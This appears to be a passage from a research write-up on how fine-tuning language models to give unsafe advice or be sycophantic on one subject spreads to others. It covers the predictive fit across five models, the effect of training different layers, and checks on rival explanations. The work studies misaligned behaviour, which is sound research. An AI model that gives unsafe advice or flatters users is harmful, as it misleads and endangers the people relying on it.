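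For each of the five models, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to the other four and used it to predict the left-out model's rates on the unfamiliar subjects. The line typically explained 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. Among the exceptions, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

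The slope hardly changed with different weight decay or with LoRA, which limits fine-tuning to small additions to the weights. These settings moved a model along the line. A developer who trained for less time to reduce unsafe answers on other subjects would usually also teach the original behaviour less well.

The choice of layers did change the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers at a time. When they used medical advice for training and home repairs as the other subject, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. The next table shows what these slopes would mean if both lines had a height of −0.5, a value chosen for illustration:

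| Unsafe answers on medicine | On home repairs, first layers trained | On home repairs, last layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 78% | 59% |

Averaged across models, training the last layers gave a lower slope than training the first layers for all ten pairs of subjects tested with unsafe advice. However, training the last layers limits the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well. At low rates of the behaviour, a lower slope can even come with more spread.

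We can also use the line to check other explanations. When an intervention reduces bad behaviour on unfamiliar subjects, we should ask whether the reduction is larger than we would expect from the weaker behaviour on the training subject. Nadaf's removal of the persona directions fails this check because it also eliminated bad advice on the training subject. Zhang and colleagues did not find a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule, which is also what we would expect from the line. To explain NARROW convincingly, we need models that behave equally badly on the training subject but differently elsewhere.

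Training different layers can produce two models that give unsafe medical advice at the same rate, but one of which gives unsafe advice about home repairs less often. The choice of layers can explain this difference, so it provides a contrastive explanation, though only at the level of training. We still don't know what the later layers do differently. Mukherjee and colleagues tried steering one of the models towards unsafe answers at different layers. Steering worked best in the middle layers, but the slope did not fall steadily with depth as it had after fine-tuning. The choice of layers also made little difference to sycophancy, which was nearly as common on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones whichever layers were trained. Any explanation of how the layers limit unsafe advice will also have to explain why they don't limit sycophancy.
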